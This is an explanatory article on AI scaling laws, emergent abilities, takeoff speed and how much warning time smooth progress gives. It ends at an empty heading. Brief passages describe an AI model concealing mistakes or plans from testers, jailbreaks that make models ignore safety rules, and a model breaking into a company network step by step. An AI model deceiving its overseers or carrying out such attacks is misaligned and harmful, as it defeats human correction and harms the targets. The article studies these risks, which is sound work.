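# Smooth scaling curves as evidence for continuous AI progress and warning time

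## What are scaling curves, and what do "continuous" and "warning time" mean?

A scaling curve is a graph of how well an AI model performs against the resources used to train it. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the best-known curve plots the model's error at predicting text against the amount of computation used in training. Researchers at OpenAI published that curve in January 2020. Over a hundred-million-fold range of computation, each tenfold increase reduced the error by about the same proportion.

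People who worry about dangerous AI care whether progress is smooth because that affects how much warning they will get. Some reason that if AI improves smoothly, weaker systems will show the problems of stronger ones early enough for somebody to fix them. Others reply that a smooth average can hide abrupt changes in what a model does, or that a smooth rise can still be too fast to act on. Both camps often use "smooth", "continuous", "slow" and "predictable" interchangeably, although the words mean different things.

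### Predicting the next word

Developers train a language model by feeding it text and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the model, so that it gives a higher probability to whatever comes next. The text is split into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. For example, in the sentence "She put the kettle on and made a cup of tea," the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary after "cup of". If "tea" gets a probability of one half, the loss on that token is the negative logarithm of one half, which is 1 bit in base 2 or 0.69 nats with the natural logarithm. The loss would be 3 bits if "tea" got one eighth, and zero if it got a probability of 1. A model's loss is the average of this quantity over a large amount of text that it did not train on, and lower is better.

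No model can bring the average loss to zero, because the earlier words don't always determine the next one. Suppose three quarters of such sentences end in "tea" and one quarter in "coffee", with nothing earlier in the sentence to show which. The best possible predictor assigns exactly those probabilities, and its average loss is 0.81 bits. A model that assigns each word a probability of one half has an average loss of 1 bit. Of that 1 bit, 0.81 bits are the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of the text itself, and the remaining 0.19 bits are the reducible loss. These names come from *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020). *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sets out the split as an exact identity, in which expected loss equals the entropy of the next token given the context plus the average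 divergence between the true probabilities and the model's.

Compute, the other axis of the graph, is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training or running a model. For training there is a handy approximation:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²³ operations. Researchers sometimes use petaflop-days as the unit. One petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so training this model takes about 6,800 petaflop-days.

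### The laws of 2020 and 2022

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of compute, model size or data. The one that started the subject comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where *L* is the loss in nats per token, *C* the training compute in petaflop-days, and *C*<sub>c</sub> a fitted constant of about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days. The constant depends on how one cuts text into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The exponent carries the content. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, which is 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. The formula gives these values (the last column is the typical probability, a geometric mean, that a model with that loss gives to the token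 that really comes next):

| Compute (petaflop-days) | Loss (nats per token) | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15% |

On logarithmic axes, the points lie on a straight line. The line is shallow, so halving the loss takes 2²⁰ (roughly a million) times the compute. This relationship holds only if the developer has enough data and divides the compute well between a bigger model and more training.

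The formula has no floor, so taken literally it implies that the loss approaches zero, which is impossible because some of the text is unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their trends "must eventually level off". They estimated that the law would fail by around 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, where the loss it predicted would fall below the minimum given by their separate formula for data. The loss at that point would be about 1.7 nats per token, though they stressed that the numbers were very uncertain. Henighan and colleagues then included the floor explicitly, modelling the loss as a constant plus a power law, and fitted this to images, video and mathematics problems. They could not yet estimate the floor for language, even with results from GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time.

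The formula that most people now mean by "scaling law" does have a floor. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The 1.69 is the floor, in nats per token. The term with *N*, the number of parameters, is the added loss from the model's finite size, and the term with *D*, the number of training tokens, is the added loss from finite training. Hoffmann's team also overturned the earlier advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan's team would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger, whereas Hoffmann's team would scale both equally, by a little over three. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model in the sum above,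 with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the data. Chinchilla had the lower loss on all 19 text collections they compared.

The printed coefficients were wrong, though. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure by reading off the colours of the dots, and could not reproduce the fit. The DeepMind team's optimiser had stopped too early, as that team later confirmed, and rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 added a further bias. The refitted law is

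$$L(N,D) = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

For Chinchilla's size and data, the original fit (with its unrounded exponents) gives a loss of 1.92 nats, of which 0.23 are reducible. The refit gives 1.97, of which 0.16 are reducible. The total rises by only about 3%, but the reducible part, which is the room left for improvement, shrinks by about 30%. Estimates of that room depend heavily on the estimate of irreducible loss, which nobody observes directly.

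The floor also changes what "ten times the compute" buys. Under the refitted law, and with the compute well divided, it removes about a third of the reducible loss. For a model like Chinchilla that amounts to less than 3% of the total, against the 11% in Kaplan's formula. More recent models are closer still to the presumed floor. For one collection of text, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) puts the floor at 0.59 bits per byte by extrapolation, and the best loss achieved at 0.64, by Kimi-K2-Base from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. (Bits per byte allow a comparison between models that cut text into different tokens.)

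Both laws are historical starting points. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still opens its account of scaling with Kaplan's, but neither formula covers the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant, or the compute that a model uses when it runs. The term "law" is also too strong, since both are curves fitted to data. Kaplan and colleagues said they had no solid theory of why the curves take this shape, and five years later *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still described the reason as unclear.

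These curves also measure loss, which is an average over all kinds of text. Neither formula covers downstream tasks, the tasks on which people test a trained model, such as doing long multiplication or finding a security hole. Kaplan's team compared this to economic growth, where the smooth total doesn't show which inventions contributed to it. This is why people are interested in emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and whose appearance the smaller models' scores did not predict.

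### Smooth, fast and predictable

In a scaling law, loss changes smoothly with compute, the number of operations used. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), assumes something similar about capability in general, namely that there will be no "large, discontinuous jumps in AI capability given continuous inputs". These inputs are computation and research effort, not calendar time, and the plan acknowledges that progress could accelerate if AI systems automate research.

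Progress is smooth over calendar time only if the inputs also grow smoothly. They roughly did from 2010 to 2024, when the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year, according to an estimate cited in the DeepMind plan. At that rate, compute grows tenfold in about 20 months. But a developer who used a thousand times more training compute for its next model would cut the loss by 29% in a single release while staying exactly on Kaplan's curve. Outsiders who saw only the releases would see a jump. Better methods have a similar effect because they lower the loss at the same compute, as Chinchilla did.

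Speed is how much changes per month or per year, and it is independent of smoothness. If a system's ability, measured on some agreed scale, doubles every week, it grows about a thousandfold in ten weeks. That progress is fast but still continuous, because each level follows a slightly lower one. Progress can also be slow and discontinuous. If a technology improves by 1% a year for decades, gains 20% overnight from one invention, and then returns to 1% a year, the jump is a discontinuity equal to about 18 years of ordinary progress. Even with the jump, the technology takes about 50 years to double in quality.

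A curve is predictable if someone could have drawn its next stretch beforehand. The textbook chapter *Takeoff* separates speed from continuity, but then describes continuity as a measure of surprise, which conflates it with predictability. A smooth curve can bend where nobody expected it to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Hoffmann formula describes the original data well when fitted to all of it. When fitted only to the smaller runs, however, it predicts the larger ones less accurately as the gap in compute widens. Task scores can surprise people more than loss does. In 2021, a group of 73 forecasters expected the best score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, to reach 63.4% by June 2023, but Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022.

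The phrase "slow takeoff" causes the most confusion. Takeoff speed refers to the calendar time between AI that matters greatly and AI far beyond human ability. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, popularised "slow takeoff" for the view that we will have very powerful AI, with correspondingly large effects on the world, before we have incredibly powerful AI. This is a claim about smoothness rather than slowness. *Takeoff* reports that Christiano's comparison was to an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster.

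Raemon's forum post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out that a smooth takeoff may well arrive sooner than an abrupt one. If moderately capable AI exists early, people use it to build better AI, and progress speeds up well before any system reaches human level. In an abrupt takeoff, AI contributes little to its own development until near the end. The word "slow" can therefore mislead readers into expecting extra decades, and Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp".

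### Jumps, precursors and warning

Progress is continuous when each level of capability is preceded by slightly lower levels, without large departures from the earlier trend. A discontinuity is a single jump worth many years of progress at the previous rate. A trend break is a lasting change in the rate itself. If a score has risen by 10 points a year, a release that adds 100 points at once is a discontinuity of ten years, while a shift to 20 points a year is a trend break. The LessWrong essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses "discontinuity" more broadly, to include a sudden switch to a faster rate of growth.

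The same essay uses older technologies for comparison. Guns began as worse weapons than crossbows and improved through the arquebus, the musket and the rifle. Their progress sped up during the industrial revolution, but without a sudden jump. Powered flight went from impossible to possible within a few years, partly because so few people were working on it and partly because there are few intermediate steps between gliding and powered flight. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a jump, because a chain reaction does not start until every part is in place.

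Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses "sharp left turn" for a scenario in which an AI's capabilities generalise widely and fast but its alignment, the fit between its aims and what its developers intended, does not. The term is narrower than "discontinuity" because it requires capabilities and alignment to diverge. A smooth record of capability would therefore not by itself show whether alignment was keeping up.

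A precursor is a weaker, observable form of a dangerous capability or failure. For example, a model that conceals a mistake from its user, but clumsily enough for a tester to catch it, could be a precursor of one that conceals a plan without being caught. Warning time is the time between the first recognisable precursor and the point at which the danger can no longer be corrected. It starts when somebody could have recognised the precursor, even if nobody did, and it may end well before any harm is visible.

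Warning time is measured in months or years, while scaling curves plot loss against compute, so the same curve can come with different warning times. Suppose a precursor to a danger appears at some level of training compute, and the danger can no longer be corrected at a hundred times that level. If compute grows fourfold a year, the warning time is about three years and four months. If it grows tenfold a year, the warning time is two years. If a developer makes the whole hundredfold increase in its next training run, the warning time is however long it takes to prepare and finish that run.

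## How does the argument from smooth scaling to warning time go?

People who argue from scaling curves to warning time start with a measurement of loss and end with a claim about how humans will behave. There are a lot of steps in between, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the next. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. Loss falls predictably with compute. Without this there is no curve to extrapolate, and developers can't tell how well their next model will predict text, let alone what else it will do.

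2. Useful and dangerous abilities follow loss smoothly. If they don't, a developer could forecast the next model's loss to two decimal places and still not know whether it can write working malware. The writer Gwern raised this about GPT-3, in a comment reprinted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Nothing in the loss figures showed beforehand at which value a model would stop being a toy.

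3. Compute and know-how grow smoothly over calendar time. Know-how here means better training methods. If a developer goes straight to a thousand times the compute, the levels in between exist on the graph but nobody trains a model at any of them.

4. Developers build the intermediate systems, and somebody observes them. A company might use a model only internally, or testers might not look for the ability that matters. The warning time then runs down without anyone knowing that it has started.

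5. The failures of intermediate systems resemble those of stronger ones. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. When people find one, the developer can patch it in the next version. This is good preparation for a much stronger model only if that model fails in similar ways. If it fails in new ways, years of successful patching will have made people overconfident.

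6. People respond in time. They have to agree on what the precursor means, and then find a fix or stop. If they don't, the warning was real but made no difference.

If each of the six premises independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is only 53%. This calculation is crude because most of the premises can fail partially. If abilities arrive in small jumps, or a government takes a year to act instead of a month, there is less time for correction but still some. Scaling curves also aren't the only reason to expect precursors, and the best-known argument for expecting them doesn't involve loss.

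### Christiano's slightly worse AI

That argument comes from *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), a blog post published two years before Kaplan's scaling law. Christiano reasoned that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. He claimed that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world, making economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. He therefore believed that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI, and he thought the gap would probably be years rather than months or decades.

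The second step is more contentious. In a debate about the post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects a sudden takeoff, objected that a system with 95% of the technology might have almost none of the impact (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

Christiano's answer depends on what people are trying to improve. Many companies want AI to be useful, so if a simple change would make their product ten times better, somebody has probably made it already. That leaves few large gains for one team to make all at once. He used the same point to explain why humans pulled so far ahead of other apes so quickly, since evolution had not been selecting apes for their ability to build technology. But he accepted that "features of the technology that aren't being optimized change rapidly all the time".

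That concession matters for warning time because developers work hard on usefulness and measure it in every model, but they don't generally train a model to deceive its testers. Christiano's reason for expecting gradual progress therefore applies to deception only insofar as deception improves along with useful abilities. The argument is stronger for hacking, because finding and exploiting a security hole draws on the same programming skill that customers pay for.

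Christiano also proposed a test for slow takeoff, which is that world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. The takeoff would be slow if output doubled between the start of 2036 and the end of 2039 and then doubled again during 2040, but fast if growth stayed near 3% until the end of 2039 and output then doubled during 2040.

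In a slow takeoff, everybody can see that something extraordinary is happening before the most dangerous period. Researchers can experiment on AIs slightly below human level, and governments have time to get involved. In a fast takeoff, researchers would need to have solved alignment beforehand, without trial and error on systems of the relevant kind. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

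The test is only an indirect measure of warning, though, because it tracks the economy. An AI could become impossible to correct before it had much effect on economic output, for example if regulators kept its products off the market. A "slow" takeoff can also be very quick by ordinary standards. The researcher Tom Davidson modelled a gradual takeoff, and *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* gives his estimate as about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them.

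### How often do technologies jump?

If slightly worse versions usually come first, sudden jumps should be rare in the history of technology. In their *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020), Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps in 38 trends across 21 areas, from the length of bridges to the temperature at which materials superconduct.

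For each trend, they estimated the rate of past progress and then calculated how many years early each new data point had arrived. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group recorded every discontinuity of more than 10 years and classed those of at least 100 years as large. They also judged subjectively whether each was "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was regular enough for the new point to be a clear break from it.

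| Size of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one (out of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| Over 10 years and robust | 20 | 16 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| At least 100 years and robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 discontinuities in the last row, since one event could break several trends. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, equaled 2,085 years of earlier progress in the speed of sending a short message across the ocean. Nuclear weapons equaled about 7,000 years of earlier progress in energy released per unit weight of explosive, but they did not clearly improve energy per dollar. An invention can therefore be an enormous jump on one measure and perhaps not on another.

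Whether progress counts as discontinuous also depends on the curve used to extrapolate past growth. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships had eleven discontinuities between 1637 and 1876 relative to a linear or exponential trend, but none relative to a hyperbola, whose growth rate keeps rising.

About a third of the trends (12 of 38) had a large, robust jump, but this overstates how common such jumps are. The group picked technologies that already looked discontinuous, and AI Impacts (2019) described the cases as probably "heavily skewed" towards large jumps. A separate LessWrong survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that a third of these would hold up under closer study, which would leave 4 in 50, or 8%. One commenter found this estimate reasonable but possibly still too high.

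This gives a low starting probability to the claim that a single advance in AI will be worth a century of earlier progress. Anyone who expects such an advance needs a reason why AI is different. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the main candidates. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.) One candidate is that intelligence might depend on a single simple algorithm that somebody could discover all at once. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. The group found none of the arguments convincing but still called the question open.

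The historical record is much weaker evidence about warning time, because AI Impacts was looking for jumps worth ten years or more of ordinary progress. Chess programs had no jump that large between 1984 and 2018, but they had one in 2007 worth a bit over five years. At the fourfold yearly growth of recent training runs, compute increases a thousandfold in five years. A five-year jump in a dangerous ability could use up all of the warning time without meeting the study's threshold for a discontinuity.

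The base rate also leaves out a measure's first rise above zero, because any such rise would count as infinitely many years of progress. Some dangerous abilities might begin this way, such as running a large cyberattack without human help. AI Impacts answers that an important new ability should also cause a jump in some broader measure on which people had already made progress, and that such jumps are rare. This is reasonable for abilities with a large economic effect, but less reassuring about an ability that nobody has used yet, since it would not show up in any broader measure until somebody used it.

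Finally, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI could greatly speed up progress without any single large step. AI Impacts acknowledged that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, though it could look much like one to people living through it.

### Releasing models one after another

OpenAI turned the argument into a policy, which it calls iterative deployment. It releases a series of increasingly capable models, watches how people use and misuse them, and applies what it learns to the next one. The main reason, according to OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), is that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one" because it gives people time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and pass regulations "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, so planning without real-world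 feedback was very difficult.

Christiano's argument implies that somebody will build weaker systems first. Iterative deployment is a way to make sure people outside the company see them. If a developer built five generations of models in secret and released only the sixth, progress would be continuous inside the company, but the public would still see a jump.

OpenAI explained in a later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, that it used to expect AGI to arrive at a single discontinuous moment. On that view, the only way to practise was to treat weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need, which is why it initially withheld GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3. It now regards the first AGI as one point in a series, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Releasing ChatGPT counts as useful practice on this newer view, though it would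 have been reckless on the old one.

The continuous view also allows OpenAI to sell its models as it develops them, and The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* pointed out that the view fits the company's commercial strategy well. This is a reason to want evidence for the view from people with less at stake, though it doesn't make the view wrong.

Iterative deployment depends on more than a gradual transition. Among other things, the intermediate models must be harmless enough to learn from. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for handling severe risks, states that the models' own limitations had until then made them safe to deploy in the areas it tracks, such as biology and cybersecurity. But it also says OpenAI was "on the cusp" of systems for which this would no longer be true. After that point, each release carries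 a risk of serious harm, and the company has to rely on its safeguards to work the first time. Testing models privately is safer, but it gives society less of the experience that was supposed to help it adapt.

The argument also assumes that lessons from one model apply to the next. OpenAI itself called insights from earlier models and different training methods "useful but not definitive for future systems". This caveat is significant because the plan is most valuable if the lessons still hold for models that are trained differently and far more capable.

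The plan also assumes that institutions can adapt as fast as new models appear. OpenAI's 2023 statement gives a reason to doubt this for the most important period. The company expected that if AI became able to accelerate its own progress, the transition might start slowly but would happen "pretty quickly in the final stages". Society might then have only months to adjust to much more dangerous systems, after having had years to adjust to chatbots.

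The argument also depends on somebody being willing to stop. OpenAI said in 2023 that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, and that AGI developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* later suggested that safety research could inform a decision on whether the whole field should slow down as it approaches systems that can improve themselves. A single company can't carry out that decision, and one that pauses alone may fall behind.

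Fortune (2026) reported that, as of September 2026, OpenAI maintained that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". In an essay on OpenAI's website that month, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki recalled that consistent returns to scaling had persuaded the company around 2017 to seek far more compute than it had planned. He promised that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. He also wrote that he was "concerned no one is prepared" for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly, and that technical work by OpenAI would not be enough.

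## Are sudden jumps in ability an artefact of how they are scored?

The argument for warning time works only if abilities improve smoothly as loss falls, but in 2022 two groups of researchers described some that apparently didn't. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives three-digit addition as an example. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, but the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%.

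Ganguli's team at the AI company Anthropic compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the seasonal average. They worried that harmful abilities could appear in the same way, and that studying small models would then not reveal them.

A few months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases and named them "emergent abilities". One example shows that flat scores across model sizes can mislead specialists. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be at fault. Google then trained PaLM, a model of broadly the same design, with about eight times the compute of GPT-3, and it beat chance.

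The model size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. Wei's team listed 14 tasks on which GPT-3 and Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA scored near chance but a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored above it. They thought better training data might be one reason. If so, a dangerous ability may appear next year in a smaller model than any that has it now.

These graphs also had few points. Ganguli's team had no GPT-3 result between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a thirteenfold gap. A steep but continuous rise across that gap would look the same as a jump.

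### How all-or-nothing scoring makes a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that researchers' choice of score had created many of the jumps. A model's answers could improve steadily without raising its score.

Suppose an answer is *k* tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability *p*. If the tokens are independent, the first two are both right with probability *p* × *p*, and the whole answer is right with probability

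$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^k = e^{-k\ell}$$

Here *ℓ* is the loss per token in nats, which equals −ln *p*. A small, steady fall in *ℓ* can therefore produce a large rise in the score, particularly when the answer is long:

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token (nats) | Average wrong tokens out of 5 | All 5 tokens right | All 20 tokens right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.61 | 4.0 | 0.03% | under 0.001% |
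| 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 3% | under 0.001% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 33% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 77% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 95% | 82% |

Raising *p* from 0.2 to 0.5 adds only 3 percentage points to the five-token score, but the same increase from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 30. The small models also look worse than they are. At *p* = 0.2, the model gets one answer in about 3,000 completely right, so it will almost certainly score zero on a 100-question test.

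The independence assumption is false. When a model adds numbers, for example, a mistake in carrying also affects the next digit. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged this but kept the formula as an approximation, and they tested its predictions on four models in the GPT-3 family, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt.

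When the team gave credit only for completely correct answers, scores rose sharply with model size on answers four or five digits long. They then scored the same answers by how many tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct them, and on this measure the models improved gradually. The team also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models got more answers completely right than they would have by chance. As the formula predicts, accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer.

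This is strong evidence about arithmetic, because only the scoring changed between the two graphs. The evidence about other tasks is less direct. Most of the models with claimed emergent abilities were private, so the team surveyed published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, over 92% appeared under just two metrics. Exact string match requires the whole answer to be right, and multiple choice grade gives a point only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability.

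The 92% figure would be weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tests used those two metrics anyway. The team therefore also rescored tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped under multiple choice grade. They used the Brier score, the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth, and the jumps disappeared.

They then deliberately produced jumps in vision models, where nobody had reported any. In a small network that compresses and reconstructs images, the average error fell smoothly as the network grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply. They also produced a jump in a model that classifies handwritten characters, by giving it credit only if it got several in a row right. These demonstrations show that the choice of score can produce a jump, but not that it explains any particular jump in a language model.

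Schaeffer and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. An article by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, concluded from their work that "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". Schaeffer and colleagues had claimed much less, writing that language models might still have emergent abilities and that only some of those previously claimed appeared to be mirages. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

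Wei's team had raised the scoring explanation a year earlier. They measured loss on six of the emergent BIG-Bench tasks and found that it was already improving in small models whose scores were flat. But they called the explanation incomplete, partly because they couldn't use it to predict the model size at which scores would start to rise. They also pointed out that jumps occur on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to pick an option and errors can't compound over a long answer.

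Schaeffer's team attributed those jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.31, it gets no credit, but a tiny improvement would earn it full credit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses this as the probability that a continuous score exceeds a threshold. This makes the score on a single question jump, but a benchmark averages over many questions. MMLU's test set has about 14,000, and if different questions cross the threshold at different model sizes, the average rises gradually. The average rises sharply only if many questions cross at about the same size, and all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain why they would.

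### When only the whole answer counts

A jump can matter even when the scoring method explains it. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a payment to an account number with one wrong digit does not reach the right person. Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that the best metric depends on what people care about.

Suppose that breaking into a company's network takes 20 steps and the attacker has to get all of them right. By the last column of the table, a model that succeeds at 80% of steps breaks in on 1% of attempts. At 95% it breaks in on 36%, and at 99% on 82%. The danger to the company rises abruptly however the test is scored, but a tester who had recorded the success rate on each step would have seen a gradual increase and could have calculated the break-in rate from it.

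Scoring a task step by step gives warning only if somebody has thought of the task and divided it into steps before a model can do it. Ganguli and colleagues emphasised that people may not discover an ability until somebody happens to give the model the right input. The public also can't rely on seeing small disasters first, because nearly all early attempts fail.

A low all-or-nothing score can also make people too relaxed. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt will get in about 63% of the time if they can make 100 independent attempts. Testers looking for this kind of danger need enough trials to distinguish a 1% success rate from zero.

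### A threshold in the loss

Some jumps remain after rescoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained over 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Three of the models had 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The researchers saved a copy of each of these three about every 43 billion tokens and tested every copy on 12 sets of questions. They plotted the scores against loss rather than model size.

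Small models did about as well as large ones with the same loss. On eight of the twelve tests, including reading comprehension and general knowledge, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, the models did no better than guessing until the loss reached about 2.2 nats per token, and then they began to improve. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, a set of mathematics word problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

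Du's team checked whether the sudden jump was an effect of the scoring by using two continuous measures on MMLU and C-Eval. The probability that the model gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but the team argued that this early improvement was not real progress on the task.

Their reasoning is easiest to see with two models that know nothing. One always puts all its probability on option A, and the other gives each of the four options 25%. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the first model gets 0 when it is right, which is a quarter of the time, and 2 when it is wrong, so it averages 1.5. The second always scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by learning not to be overconfident, without learning anything about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence of knowledge, and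 the models tested didn't get below it until they passed the threshold.

Du and colleagues made the same objection to the LaMDA result. They calculated that only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four tasks where Schaeffer's team had found smooth progress. This is weaker evidence than their results on MMLU and C-Eval, because it relies on their hypothesis about how Schaeffer's team normalised the scores. The objection still matters when looking for precursors. A continuous score can rise because a model is learning what answers usually look like, and a tester could mistake this for the beginning of the ability itself.

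The researchers didn't try continuous measures on the mathematics problems, so compounding errors could still explain the flat stretch there. The loss threshold of 2.2 depends on their text and how they split it into tokens, so it can't be applied to another company's models. Scores also rose gradually once the loss was below the threshold, which is closer to a trend break than to a discontinuity.

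A rise in scores could still surprise people. Another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and trained on at most 500 billion tokens each, all stayed close to chance on the four difficult tests. Somebody who had seen only those models would have had no upward trend on the difficult tests to extrapolate, although the loss was falling throughout and scores on the easier tests were improving.

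### Luck between training runs

Scaling graphs usually show one model at each size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that this can create a jump by chance. A model's random seed sets its initial parameters and the order in which it sees the training data. The researchers trained small models with hundreds of different seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

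At many sizes, some models could handle the longer sums and others of the same size could not, with few in between. As the models got bigger, the share of successful ones rose gradually, but the most common result changed suddenly from failure to success. This split remained when the team replaced exact scoring with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer.

Suppose 10% of training runs produce an ability at one model size, 50% at the next size up and 90% at the one after. A developer who trains one model at each size has about a 40% chance of seeing the first two fail and the third succeed. The graph would then show a sudden jump at the largest size, even though the probability of success rose steadily. One model's lack of an ability is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the next model of the same size will also lack it.

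Some of the abruptness was real. No single-layer model learned the longer sums, however wide it was, and successful models appeared suddenly at three layers. But models had to be much larger than this minimum before most runs succeeded.

Zhao and colleagues also tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models. Training one from scratch 80 times would have been too expensive, so they reset part of each model's final layers and retrained it on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the 80 versions of the half-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it couldn't produce valid answers, and the other scored at least 25%. The split persisted when the team measured loss instead of accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored at about the level of guessing or better. This experiment mostly tests whether models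 learn the format of multiple-choice questions, and it doesn't show how much luck affects the abilities of the largest models.

### What has each side established?

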